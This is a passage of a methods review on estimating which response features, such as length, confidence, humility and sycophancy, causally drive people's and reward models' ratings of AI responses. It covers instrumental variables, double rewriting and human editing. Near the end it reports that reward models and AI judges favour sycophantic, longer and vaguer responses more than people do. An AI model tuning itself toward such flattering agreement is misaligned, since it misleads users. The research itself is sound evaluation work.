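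The best Llama model had a median score of 0.718. The score is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual directions of change, so a typical rewrite was about 46 degrees off and moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Each prompt asked for three changes at once, and some of the error came from making them in the wrong proportions. Adding "don't change anything else" to the prompt did not help. Generating many rewrites and keeping the closest one did help, but it took a lot of computation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be more precise.

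### The size of the bias

Suppose that ratings depend on length, $L$, in hundreds of words, and on the number of correct facts, $F$:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta L_i + \gamma F_i + u_i.$$

The instruction raises average length by $\pi$ and the average number of facts by $\varphi$. It therefore raises the average rating by $\beta\pi + \gamma\varphi$. Dividing by the first stage gives

$$\frac{\beta\pi + \gamma\varphi}{\pi} = \beta + \frac{\delta}{\pi}, \qquad \delta = \gamma\varphi.$$

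Here $\delta$ is the instruction's direct effect, the part that does not act through length. If the instruction also adds facts, headings and caveats, $\delta$ is the sum of their contributions. These can partly cancel, since raters may like the facts and dislike the caveats.

In the invented study, the instruction added 60 words and 1.5 points, which gave an estimate of 2.5 points per 100 words. If 0.75 of the 1.5 points came from added facts, the true effect of length is $0.75/0.6 = 1.25$ points per 100 words, and the other 1.25 is bias from the facts. A subtler instruction that added the same facts but only 10 words would increase that bias to $0.75/0.1 = 7.5$. The estimate would then be 8.75, which is seven times the true effect and further from it than the ordinary regression's estimate of 5.

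A gentle instruction is therefore better only if it reduces the side effects by a larger proportion than it reduces the change in length. Researchers can check this in a pilot study.

### Separating features with several instructions

If a researcher can find a second instruction with different side effects, the two together can separate length from facts. Suppose a third group of responses comes from a model with the instruction "say the same things in more words". Compared with no instruction, the average changes are:

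| Instruction | Words added | Facts added | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer in detail" | 60 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| "Say the same things in more words" | 80 | 0 | 1.0 |

This gives two equations with two unknowns:

$$0.6\,\beta + 0.25\,\gamma = 1.5, \qquad 0.8\,\beta + 0\,\gamma = 1.0.$$

The second equation gives $\beta = 1.25$ points per 100 words. Length therefore accounts for 0.75 points of the first instruction's gain. Dividing the remaining 0.75 points by 0.25 facts gives $\gamma = 3$ points per fact. Two-stage least squares with both instructions as instruments and both features as treatments gives the same estimates.

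With 4,000 ratings in each of the three groups and the same noise as before, the 95% interval for length runs from about 0.15 to 2.35 points per 100 words. The interval for facts is much wider, from about −0.2 to 6.2 points per fact, because the instructions barely change the number of facts.

As with length and warmth in the previous section, the method works only if the instructions change the features in different proportions. Formally, the table of first-stage effects, with a row for each instruction and a column for each feature, must have rank equal to the number of features. This means that the table must contain that many rows, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

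The researcher must also identify and measure every affected feature that raters care about. Padding might make responses tedious to read. If that lowered ratings by 0.4 points, the extra words themselves must have raised them by 1.4, so the true effect of length would be $1.4/0.8 = 1.75$. The value of a fact would fall to $(1.5 - 0.6 \times 1.75)/0.25 = 1.8$. Leaving out this one side effect would make both estimates wrong. The researcher could measure readability and add a third instruction to separate its effect, but that instruction would probably have side effects of its own.

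The equations also assume that an extra word is worth the same under both instructions. The numbers in the table would be the same if facts were worth nothing and length were worth 2.5 points per 100 words on the questions where "answer in detail" adds text, but 1.25 points on the questions where the padding instruction adds text. To choose between these explanations, the researcher could compare the two instructions separately for each kind of question.

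### What overidentification tests miss

When there are more instruments than features, the researcher can test whether the instruments give consistent estimates. Suppose a fourth group of responses comes from a model instructed to "write in full sentences", and this instruction adds 40 words and no facts. The earlier estimates predict a gain of $0.4 \times 1.25 = 0.5$ points. If ratings instead rise by 2 points, the discrepancy is nearly four standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Econometricians call this an overidentification test. The usual version combines the discrepancies for all the instruments into one statistic.

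A rejection doesn't show which instrument is faulty, or even that one is, since valid instruments can also give different estimates. The test can also miss large violations. In this example, a discrepancy must exceed about 0.76 points to be statistically significant, so the test would miss a leak of 0.75 points in the new instruction about half the time.

The test has no power when the instruments' effects on ratings through other features are proportional to their effects on the feature being studied. Suppose "answer in detail" adds 60 words and raises ratings by 1.5 points, while "answer thoroughly" adds 90 words and raises them by 2.25. Both give an estimate of 2.5 points per 100 words, and the estimates would agree in a sample of any size, even if half of each gain came from added facts rather than length. Different wordings of one request are likely to have this problem. Agreement is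 more persuasive when the instructions have very different side effects, as instructions to pad and to add detail do.

If the instruments disagree, the researcher can report a range. Apfel and Windmeijer (2022) discuss a set of estimates obtained by relaxing the model just enough to fit the data. An instrument with its own effect on the outcome belongs in the regression as a control, so the researcher can use each instruction in turn as the instrument and the others as controls. With separate groups for each instruction, this means comparing each group with the uninstructed one. If the model includes only length, the two instructions in the table give estimates of 2.5 and 1.25. The true effect lies in that range if length has the same effect everywhere and at least one instruction affects the outcome only through length.

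### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to cancel some off-target changes without listing them. The method, the rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator, measures how a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or positive sentiment. A language model rewrites each response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The estimator compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and does not use the original's score.

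Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, and let $R$ be the reward. The estimated effect for a response to prompt $x$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
W=1:&\quad R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big),\\
W=0:&\quad R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).
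\end{aligned}$$

Averaging the first line gives the effect among responses that originally had the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect among those that did not. The overall estimate is the mean of these two averages, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

One of the paper's examples is a film review that starts with a vowel and contains many typos. Its reward is −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Rewriting this version to start with a vowel again left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives a far more plausible effect of zero.

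The proof that RATE works relies on two assumptions. $Z$ denotes the properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ denotes those it may change, such as typos.

- *Errors don't depend on direction*: each rewrite draws a new $\xi$ from the same distribution, whether it adds or removes the attribute.
- *Additivity*: the reward is a sum, $R = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi)$, so typos cost the same whatever the attribute or topic.

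For a response that starts with the attribute, let $\xi'$ come from the first rewrite and $\xi''$ from the second. The expected difference in reward is

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + E\,R_\xi(x,\xi'')\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + E\,R_\xi(x,\xi')\big] = R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z).$$

The two expectations cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution. If the rewrite were compared with the original, the estimate would include the effect of replacing the original's typos with the rewriter's clean text. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions under which imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer.

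The researchers tested RATE where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. In one experiment, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, comparing the original reviews directly and comparing them with single rewrites both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and selected about 9,000 film reviews so that length became increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As the correlation increased, the direct comparison changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, but RATE's estimate again stayed near zero. In a third test, RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness stayed nearly constant when the researchers made helpful responses more likely to be complex.

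When they applied RATE to widely used reward models, it gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. They suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may mainly reflect other differences between long and short responses in the evaluation data. Two of the models were an original and a version its developers had revised to reduce length bias, among other problems. RATE suggested that the revision had reduced length bias less than the simple comparison implied.

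### When double rewriting does not help

RATE removes changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as correcting typos, but not changes that reverse with the attribute. For example, a model often adds facts when it lengthens a response and drops them when it shortens the response again. The long version then contains more facts than the short one, whichever the researcher started from. If this happened in the invented study, double rewriting would leave the estimate at 2.5 points per 100 words.

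A perturbation meant to make a response more verbose can easily add information too, as in an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The short response states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling, that it should last at least 30 minutes a day, and that it lowers cortisol. A rater who prefers the verbose version may be rewarding the added information rather than the verbosity.

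Some evidence also suggests that rewriting errors depend on direction. *RewardExplainer* (2026) asked AI judges to rate the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. When the rewriter followed direct instructions, the first judge gave an average of 9.38 to rewrites that added an attribute and 7.97 to those that removed one. A second judge also scored additions higher, at 9.44 against 8.43. These scores don't prove that RATE's first assumption fails, because a low score might mean that the attribute was still present rather than that something else had changed. When a more elaborate procedure guided the rewriter with evidence, the first judge's averages were nearly equal, at 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals.

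Incomplete corrections cause a different error. Suppose each rewrite fixes 70% of the remaining typos, so a text with 100 typos has 30 after one rewrite and 9 after two. The version rewritten twice has fewer typos, and it has the attribute only if the original response did. The resulting errors cancel in the overall average if the responses that originally had the attribute and those that didn't are equally numerous and started with equally many typos, but they bias the separate estimate for each group.

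Some texts also have no sensible counterpart with the attribute changed. Reber and colleagues requested a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, and the double rewrite was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They advise using only data in which the attribute is well defined.

### Using double rewrites with human raters

The original tests of RATE used only automatic scorers. Bharadwaj and colleagues later showed people doubly rewritten pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The majority chose the more sycophantic response in about half of the pairs, while AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%. This is good evidence that the AI judges differed from people, but weaker evidence of how people value sycophancy, because with 100 pairs the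 95% interval around 50% extends about 10 percentage points in each direction.

A study of human preferences could assign each rater one of the two rewrites by coin toss and use that assignment as an instrument for length.

Such a study would need far more ratings than RATE needs reward scores. A reward model gives the same text the same score each time, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. People's ratings are much noisier, so the sample sizes calculated in the previous section still apply. Additivity is also doubtful for human ratings. For example, a spelling mistake might lower the rating of a confident medical answer more than that of a casual chat, and a response already near the top of the scale can't gain much from any improvement.

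The researcher should also check the rewrites before anyone rates them. In *VoirDire*, a study of AI judges, Shin and Sala (2026) told the rewriter to keep the original claims and numbers when making a text more concise, and they used only pairs that passed automatic preservation checks. A study of human raters could apply the same filter before the coin toss. The results would then apply only to responses that the model can shorten or lengthen without changing the content.

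### Controlling for the rest of the text

Another approach uses a language model's internal representation of a text to adjust statistically for the text's other features without having to name them. Imai and Nakamura train a neural network to predict people's ratings from this representation. The network compresses the representation into a shorter summary, which they call a deconfounder, and then makes separate predictions for texts with and without the feature of interest. A second model estimates the propensity score, the probability that a text with a given summary has the feature. The final estimate of the feature's effect on ratings combines the two models.

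They applied this to an earlier experiment in which 1,886 people rated politicians' biographies from 0 to 100. A military background raised ratings by an estimated 4.85 points, with a 95% interval from 1.90 to 8.58. Two older text-adjustment methods gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points on the same data, and the second is hard to believe. These methods may have failed because their propensity scores were all below 0.01 or above 0.99, which left no comparable biographies with and without military service.

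Imai and Nakamura also ran simulations in which they knew the true effect, so they could check whether their estimates were correct. Their method was accurate when the feature was separable from the confounders. When they defined the feature and a confounder by overlapping topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator", every method, including theirs, did poorly. Extreme propensity scores can reveal this problem. Imai and Nakamura also suggest asking a person or a model to change only the feature in the original texts, collecting new ratings, and checking whether the estimate stays about the same.

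Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, explain why a more detailed representation can make adjustment worse. Let $e$ be the probability that a text has the feature, given its representation. Anyone guessing from the representation will be wrong with a probability of at least $\min(e, 1-e)$. Call the average of this minimum $R_b$. Every text with $e$ between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ adds at least $\alpha$ to the average, so

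$$\Pr(\alpha \leq e \leq 1-\alpha) \leq \frac{R_b}{\alpha}.$$

If the best possible guess from the representation about whether a text has the feature is wrong only 1% of the time, at most 10% of texts have between a 0.1 and 0.9 probability of having it. The other texts have few counterparts for comparison. This can happen even if texts with and without the feature overlap substantially on the confounders, because the representation also encodes the words that define the feature.

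Their remedy is to delete those words before learning the representation. In simulations with a true effect of 0.5, an unadjusted comparison was off by 0.110 on average. Weighting texts by propensity scores from a full topic model reduced the error to 0.090, and 99.98% of the scores were extreme. Deleting the defining words first reduced the error to 0.009, with 1.7% of the scores extreme. Removing all linear information about the feature afterwards left the error at 0.110, because it also removed the signal needed to adjust for confounders. This result is a reason for caution about the similar step in Feldman and colleagues' steering pipeline, although that step worked in their own simulations.

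Masking suits features that depend on identifiable words, such as hedging, where a researcher can hide "perhaps" and "might". It is less suited to length, because no list of words defines length and replacing each word with a blank would preserve the word count. Agreement with the user is also hard to mask because it depends partly on what the user said. For length and agreement, controlling the differences when producing the texts is safer than trying to remove them afterwards.

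### Texts edited by people

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, rely on human editors instead of a statistical adjustment. They studied intellectual humility, which includes admitting uncertainty and respecting opposing views. One group of participants wrote arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, with or without humility. A second group edited each argument to remove the humility, or add it if it was missing, and leave everything else the same. A third group rated the results.

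They distinguish the effect of showing people a humble document from the effect of humility itself. Let $Y(t,z)$ be the rating of a text with humility $t$ and other features $z$, and let $Z(1)$ and $Z(0)$ be the other features that humble and non-humble documents have. The effect of the document is

$$\tau_d = E\big[Y(1,Z(1)) - Y(1,Z(0))\big] + \tau_t, \qquad \tau_t = E\big[Y(1,Z(0)) - Y(0,Z(0))\big].$$

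The first term is the effect of everything that accompanies humility, and $\tau_t$ is the effect of humility alone. If an edit preserves the other features, comparing an original with its edit removes the first term. For each argument, the estimator takes the difference between the average ratings of the humble and non-humble versions. It then averages these differences across arguments, so that arguments with many edits don't count more than others.

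The study collected 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts. Separate ratings of humility showed that 5.95% of the edits had changed humility in the opposite direction from the one intended, and the study excluded these. On a five-point scale, humility made arguments seem 0.57 points less aggressive to raters, but also 0.17 points less informative and 0.16 points less persuasive. It had no detectable effect on how much raters thought they would enjoy a conversation with the author.

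These estimates can be wrong if an edit changes more than the intended feature. In one published example, the original calls for gun control to pass "immediately", and the humble version says it "should be passed soon". The edit weakens the demand as well as the confidence, and a weaker demand could itself be less persuasive. The humility ratings don't measure this change. But anyone can compare the two versions and judge what else changed, which is much harder to do with a neural network's summary of a text.

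Tierney and colleagues also used their data to test other methods. They selected texts so that respectfulness became a confounder, and adjusted the ratings to strengthen its effect. Two methods based on language models missed the effect of humility, while weighting based on simple word counts usually recovered it. This result agrees with the masking study, though two researchers worked on both papers.

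The same design could work for AI responses. People would edit what a model wrote, and each rater would see a randomly chosen version. This would work better for testing confidence of wording than length, because people, like models, have difficulty adding 60 words without adding information.

### Bounding the remaining leak

Some off-target changes will probably remain whatever the design. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, present methods for drawing conclusions when the exclusion restriction may hold only approximately. The simplest replaces the assumption that the direct effect is zero with a range of plausible values. For any given direct effect $\delta$, the effect of length is

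$$\beta(\delta) = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect} - \delta}{\text{first stage}} = \frac{1.5 - \delta}{0.6}.$$

If $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 point, the effect of length is between 0.83 and 2.5 points per 100 words. This range allows for the leak but not for chance. Combining the 95% intervals for every value of $\delta$ in the range gives a wider interval, from about −0.6 to 4.0. If the first stage were only 10 words, the same uncertainty about $\delta$ would give a range of 5 to 15 points per 100 words, even before allowing for chance.

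The range for the direct effect should come from evidence about the instruction. The researcher might find that "answer in detail" adds 0.25 facts on average, and judge that a fact is plausibly worth between 0 and 4 points. Multiplying these limits by 0.25 gives a direct effect between 0 and 1 point. If the instruction also adds caveats that raters dislike, the lower limit should be negative. It is best to choose the range before seeing the ratings.

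A researcher can also report how large a leak would overturn the conclusion. In the invented study, a direct effect of 1.5 points would mean that length had no effect. But a direct effect of about 0.62 points would be enough for the 95% interval to include zero, and the leak through facts is larger, at 0.75 points.

van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, suggest estimating the direct effect in a subsample where the instrument doesn't affect the treatment, and then using that estimate in the method of Conley and colleagues. For AI responses, the subsample could be questions that get equally long answers with and without the instruction. If raters still gave the instructed answers 0.5 points more, perhaps because the instruction added bold type, subtracting this would reduce the estimated effect of length from 2.5 to $(1.5 - 0.5)/0.6 \approx 1.67$. The researcher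 should use a pilot to choose the kinds of question, because individual pairs can be equally long by chance.

This correction assumes that the direct effect is the same whether or not the instruction makes the answer longer. That might be reasonable for bold type, but it is probably wrong for facts. An instruction that adds no words to an answer can add few facts, so finding no direct effect on those questions would not rule out a large one on questions where answers do get longer.

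## Separating what the text contains from what the rater perceives

A researcher can add "there is no doubt that" to a response, but can't make the rater notice it. Some raters will find the new version more confident, some will skim past the phrase, and others will already have found the original confident. The methods described so far treat a feature as a property of the text, the same for every reader. The perceived feature is the feature as a particular rater notices or judges it, and it comes one step later:

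$$\text{instruction} \rightarrow \text{written feature} \rightarrow \text{perceived feature} \rightarrow \text{rating}$$

Only the instruction is randomized, and other parts of the text can also affect perception. For example, Feldman and colleagues note that many small features of a comment may affect how civil it seems.

Developers control the text, so they usually need to know the effect of the written feature. The effect of the perceived feature helps explain why ratings changed, and it can be easier to study when nobody can assign the feature itself. *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data* (2022) explains that an experimenter can't change a fixed trait such as an author's gender, but can often change what readers believe about it.

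### Why a regression on perceptions misleads

A rater who likes a response may judge it more accurate for that reason, which psychologists call a halo effect. In a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Chen and colleagues cite, students who saw a lecturer behave warmly also found his accent and appearance more appealing than students who saw the same man behave coldly. The simplest way to estimate the effect of perceived accuracy is to ask raters how accurate each response seemed and regress their ratings on the answers. If raters of AI responses show a similar halo effect, perceived accuracy will predict ratings in this regression even if it has no effect on them.

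One perception can also influence another. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared human and AI texts and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time. Yet they tended to assume that the text they found easier was the human one. A regression of liking on perceived human authorship could therefore include the effect of readability.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people editing scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits when the original came from an AI model, but most of this difference disappeared after controlling for how readable they found the abstract. The study concludes that perceived readability explains the confidence. That may be right, but people may also have judged the abstract more readable because they felt good about their edits. Randomly assigning the source of the abstract would not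 settle this, because it would not randomise perceived readability. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, make the same point about psychology experiments in general, and add that errors in measuring a perception can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient.

### Using the written feature as an instrument

In the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper on texts as treatments, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose using the feature written into a text as an instrument for the feature a reader perceives. Their main method assumes that a text's features are the same for every reader, but voters may disagree about what counts as a military background, just as raters may disagree about what sounds confident.

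As before, $T_i$ is the written feature (1 if present, 0 if absent) and $U_i$ is the other features that affect ratings. $\tilde T_i(t,u)$ is whether rater $i$ would perceive the feature, which depends on both. Imai and Nakamura adjust for $U_i$ with the deconfounder from their main method, which again requires separability. They don't need to adjust for differences between raters, such as a trusting nature that affects both perceptions and ratings, because raters don't choose which texts they see.

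The method then needs two assumptions, which hold $U_i$ fixed:

- *Monotonicity*: $\tilde T_i(1,u) \geq \tilde T_i(0,u)$. Adding the feature never stops a rater from perceiving it, and it makes some raters perceive it who otherwise would not.
- *Exclusion*: $Y_i(\tilde t,1,u) = Y_i(\tilde t,0,u)$. The written feature affects the rating only through the perceived one.

If $f(R_i)$ is the deconfounder, calculated from the model's internal representation $R_i$, the effect of perceiving the feature is

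$$\beta = \frac{\int \big(E[Y_i \mid T_i=1, f(R_i)] - E[Y_i \mid T_i=0, f(R_i)]\big)\,dF(R_i)}{\int \big(E[\tilde T_i \mid T_i=1, f(R_i)] - E[\tilde T_i \mid T_i=0, f(R_i)]\big)\,dF(R_i)}.$$

Dividing the written feature's effect on ratings by its effect on the share of raters who perceive it gives a local average treatment effect for raters who perceive the feature only when the text contains it. The neural network that learns the deconfounder must now predict perceptions as well as ratings.

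A study that edits only the confident phrases and assigns the two versions at random doesn't need the deconfounder. The formula becomes an ordinary Wald ratio with perception in the denominator. A researcher could also use a random instruction as the instrument, but off-target changes would again be a problem.

Monotonicity is easy to accept for military service, since readers should not notice a military career that isn't in the biography. It is less certain for tone, because a sceptical rater might read "there is no doubt" as bluster and judge the response less confident with the phrase than without it.

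The extension is so far only theoretical. Imai and Nakamura did not use it in their simulations or their analysis of candidate biographies. Their companion paper, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025), assumes that the feature does not vary across respondents. No published study appears to have applied the extension to ratings of AI responses.

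*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment on political campaigning in the US and UK, is the closest application. It used random assignment as an instrument for what participants thought they had seen. In the US, 95.2% of participants assigned to AI outreach identified the source correctly, compared with 65.1% of those assigned to human outreach. If everyone who was wrong named the other source, the assignment changed the share who perceived AI by about 60 percentage points. The estimated effect of perceiving AI would then be about 1.7 times the intention-to-treat effect.

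Psychologists have the same problem with internal states, which they can't assign. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* (Mathur, 2025) recommends using instrumental variables. Its example is a multisite study of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The manipulation had worked only partially, but the instrumental-variable analysis supported the study's original finding of no effect.

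### An invented case

Suppose 70% of raters call a response confident when it contains confident wording, and 20% do so when it doesn't. The confident version scores 3 points higher on average. The estimated effect of perceiving confidence is

$$\frac{3}{0.70 - 0.20} = 6 \text{ points}.$$

Under monotonicity, 20% of raters perceive confidence in both versions, 30% perceive it in neither, and 50% perceive it only in the confident version. Exclusion implies that the wording changes ratings only among that 50%, so their ratings must rise by an average of 6 points to produce an overall gain of 3. The estimate does not measure how perceiving confidence would affect the other half's ratings, and raters who overlooked the confident wording might have disliked it if they had noticed it.

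A yes-or-no question also hides differences of degree, which can inflate the estimate just as a cut-off at 250 words did for length. Asking raters to judge confidence on a scale avoids this.

### Influence without noticing

Imai and Nakamura acknowledge that exclusion may not be credible, because a feature can influence people who don't notice it. Suppose confident wording adds 1 point to every rater's score whether or not they notice it. Only 2 of the 3 points then come from perceived confidence, and the estimate should be $2/0.5 = 4$. If the wording adds that point only for the 30% who never perceive confidence, the direct effect averages 0.3 points across all raters, and the estimate should be $2.7/0.5 = 5.4$.

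This could happen through processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) notes that readers often treat ease as a sign of truth. A sentence without qualifications may be easier to read, so a rater might trust it more without thinking of it as confident. In that study's experiment, 81 participants gave fluent falsehoods an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. A sample this small could miss a modest ability to tell them apart, but the results gave no sign that fluency had made readers suspicious.

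General polish can also change several judgments at once. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed scientific texts repeatedly between AI systems. Readers found the final versions more credible and their level of confidence more appropriate, whether the originals were hedged or assertive. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), a video experiment, reducing visual clarity lowered average fluency from 86.7 to 57.2 and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. The number of participants who thought somebody had altered the video also rose from 22 to 126. If researchers had used clarity as an instrument to estimate how fluency affects credibility, their estimate would have included the effect of this suspicion.

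Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, suggests judging exclusion separately for people whose treatment the instrument never changes. Here, that means asking whether confident wording could affect the ratings of people who perceive confidence in both versions, and separately of those who perceive it in neither. Confident wording may also read more fluently, which is a reason to doubt exclusion for both groups.

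The assumptions can also be partly tested when raters choose between responses. Perceiving confidence can change a rater's chance of choosing a response by at most 100 percentage points, so if the assumptions hold, the wording cannot raise the win rate by more than it raises the share of raters who perceive confidence. If the win rate rises by 8 points and that share by only 5, at least one assumption is wrong. Passing this test is only weak evidence for the assumptions, because even a large direct effect of the wording on raters' choices could stay within the limit.

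### Mistaken answers

Raters' answers about what they perceived may also be wrong. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment in which about half of 4,907 Americans read tips for spotting false news. Those who read the tips then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% were right on each question taken alone, but only 65.6% got all three right at the first attempt. The original instrumental-variable analysis counted only those 65.6% as having absorbed the tips.

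Someone who missed a question might still have learned something. Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% absorbed the tips, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Dividing the same intention-to-treat effect by 65.6% instead of 83.6% makes the estimated effect about 27% larger.

Their method uses the pattern of answers to at least three questions. Let $q$ be the share of people who truly absorbed the treatment, and let $d_j$ be how much more likely they are than others to pass question $j$. If the errors on different questions are independent, the covariance between the answers to questions $j$ and $k$ is

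$$\text{Cov}_{jk} = d_j\,d_k\,q(1-q).$$

The full pattern of answers to all three questions determines $q$, although these covariances alone don't. A study of raters could similarly ask how certain, assertive and hesitant a response sounded. However, a halo effect could make the errors dependent, because a rater who enjoyed the response might answer all three questions generously.

The method also assumes that treatment has no average effect on people who would not perceive the feature under treatment, so it doesn't solve the problem of unnoticed influence. It estimates a different quantity because it divides by the share who would perceive the feature under treatment, not by the change in that share. In the invented case, this gives $3/0.7 \approx 4.3$ points, which is the average effect of the confident wording among the 70% who would call the response confident, including those who would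 do so without that wording.

### Asking before or after the rating

Asking raters to judge a response's confidence before they score it primes them to pay attention to confidence. Hauser and colleagues describe research in which the ease of a recall task affected later judgments only when participants first rated how easy it had been. A question can also remove an effect. In another experiment they discuss, sorrow made people less satisfied with their lives unless they had first described their feelings.

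Asking raters about confidence after they rate the response avoids priming, but the rating may then influence their answer. Suppose each extra point in the rating makes a rater 1 percentage point more likely to call the response confident. In the invented case, the 3-point gain in ratings would widen the gap in perceived confidence from 50 to 53 percentage points and lower the estimate from 6 to about 5.7, a small error. But suppose nobody notices the wording and it raises ratings by 3 points entirely through fluency. The halo effect would still produce a gap of 3 percentage points in reported confidence, and the estimate would be $3/0.03 = 100$ points, the whole length of the scale.

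Memory is another problem. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* asked its detailed questions about perception last, after many others, and suggests that this made exact recall harder.

Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the related choice of when to measure a trait that may change how people respond to a treatment. They show that if the outcome is yes or no and priming could have an effect of any size, measuring the trait before the treatment means the treatment effect could be anywhere between −100 and +100 percentage points. In practice, priming may be much milder. They cite one study in which the order of questions made little difference, and another with similar results whether the trait was measured just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. But they caution against assuming that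 this holds for other experiments.

Researchers can test for priming by randomising the order of the questions. Hauser and colleagues recommend this, or running the experiment both with and without the manipulation check, but found that few psychologists do either. Of the 204 papers with manipulation checks that they examined, 180 used verbal checks and always asked them at the same point. For AI responses, a researcher could ask half of the raters about confidence before they rate the response, and compare the effect of the wording on ratings between the two halves. However, half of the ratings may then be primed, and detecting a difference between two effects takes many more ratings than detecting either effect alone.

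It is often better to use separate groups of raters, one to score the responses and another to judge how confident they sound. The Wald ratio uses only the average difference in each group, so nobody has to answer both questions. Suppose the study has 4,000 ratings of each version, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and another 500 people judge the confidence of each version. The standard error of the 6-point estimate would be about 0.95, compared with about 0.89 if the researcher knew the exact change in perception. An extra 1,000 judgments would be enough, provided that they are independent and both groups come from the same population.

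Using separate groups prevents the question from affecting the ratings, but people asked about confidence may look for it more carefully than ordinary raters. If 85% of them notice the confident wording instead of 70%, the estimate falls from 6 to about 4.6. These people may also like or dislike what they read, so some halo effect could remain even though they never give a rating.

Researchers could instead ask raters to explain their scores and count how many mention confidence. This is less likely to reveal what the study is about, but many raters who notice the wording won't mention it. If only 40% of those who perceive confidence mention it, the measured difference between the versions shrinks from 50 percentage points to 20, and the estimate rises from 6 to 15.

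## Experiments that changed the responses raters saw

In several experiments, researchers changed AI responses and measured how people's judgments changed. These experiments estimated the effect of an instruction or a rewrite, and none used the change as an instrument. Most did not measure how much the intended feature differed between the responses people saw, which an instrumental-variable analysis would need for its first stage.

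### Early evidence on agreement and assertiveness

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used a regression to predict which of two responses people had chosen, without randomising anything. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and the regression made its predictions from these labels. It was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

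The same researchers tested whether people would choose a well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. People tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably. Agreement and accuracy changed together in this test, so it estimates only their combined effect. Someone who chose the false response may have liked the agreement or believed a convincing argument. To separate the two effects, a reanalysis would need pairs in which agreement and accuracy vary separately, with a measure of each.

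Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came closer to the design discussed here in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to write responses that were more or less assertive or complex, and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive responses. This result shows how the instruction to be assertive affected perceived accuracy, but the instruction may also have changed the claims the models made. Estimating the effect of assertiveness itself would require measuring how assertive each response was and independently counting its errors.

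Later experiments compared versions of the same response, or responses with several degrees of sycophancy. Their results suggest that the size and sometimes the direction of these effects dep
end on what the researchers compared.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's choices with those of preference models on the doubly rewritten pairs described earlier. They recruited 300 participants in the US and UK for each feature except vagueness. The responses in the vagueness pairs answered technical questions about language research, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Judges could choose either response or a tie, and the majority vote of three judges decided each result.

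People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also chose vague responses much more often than people did. For lists, both people and reward models chose the formatted version about 90% of the time. For sycophancy, their average rates were similar, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. A reward model can therefore match people's average preference for a feature while often disagreeing with them about which response is better.

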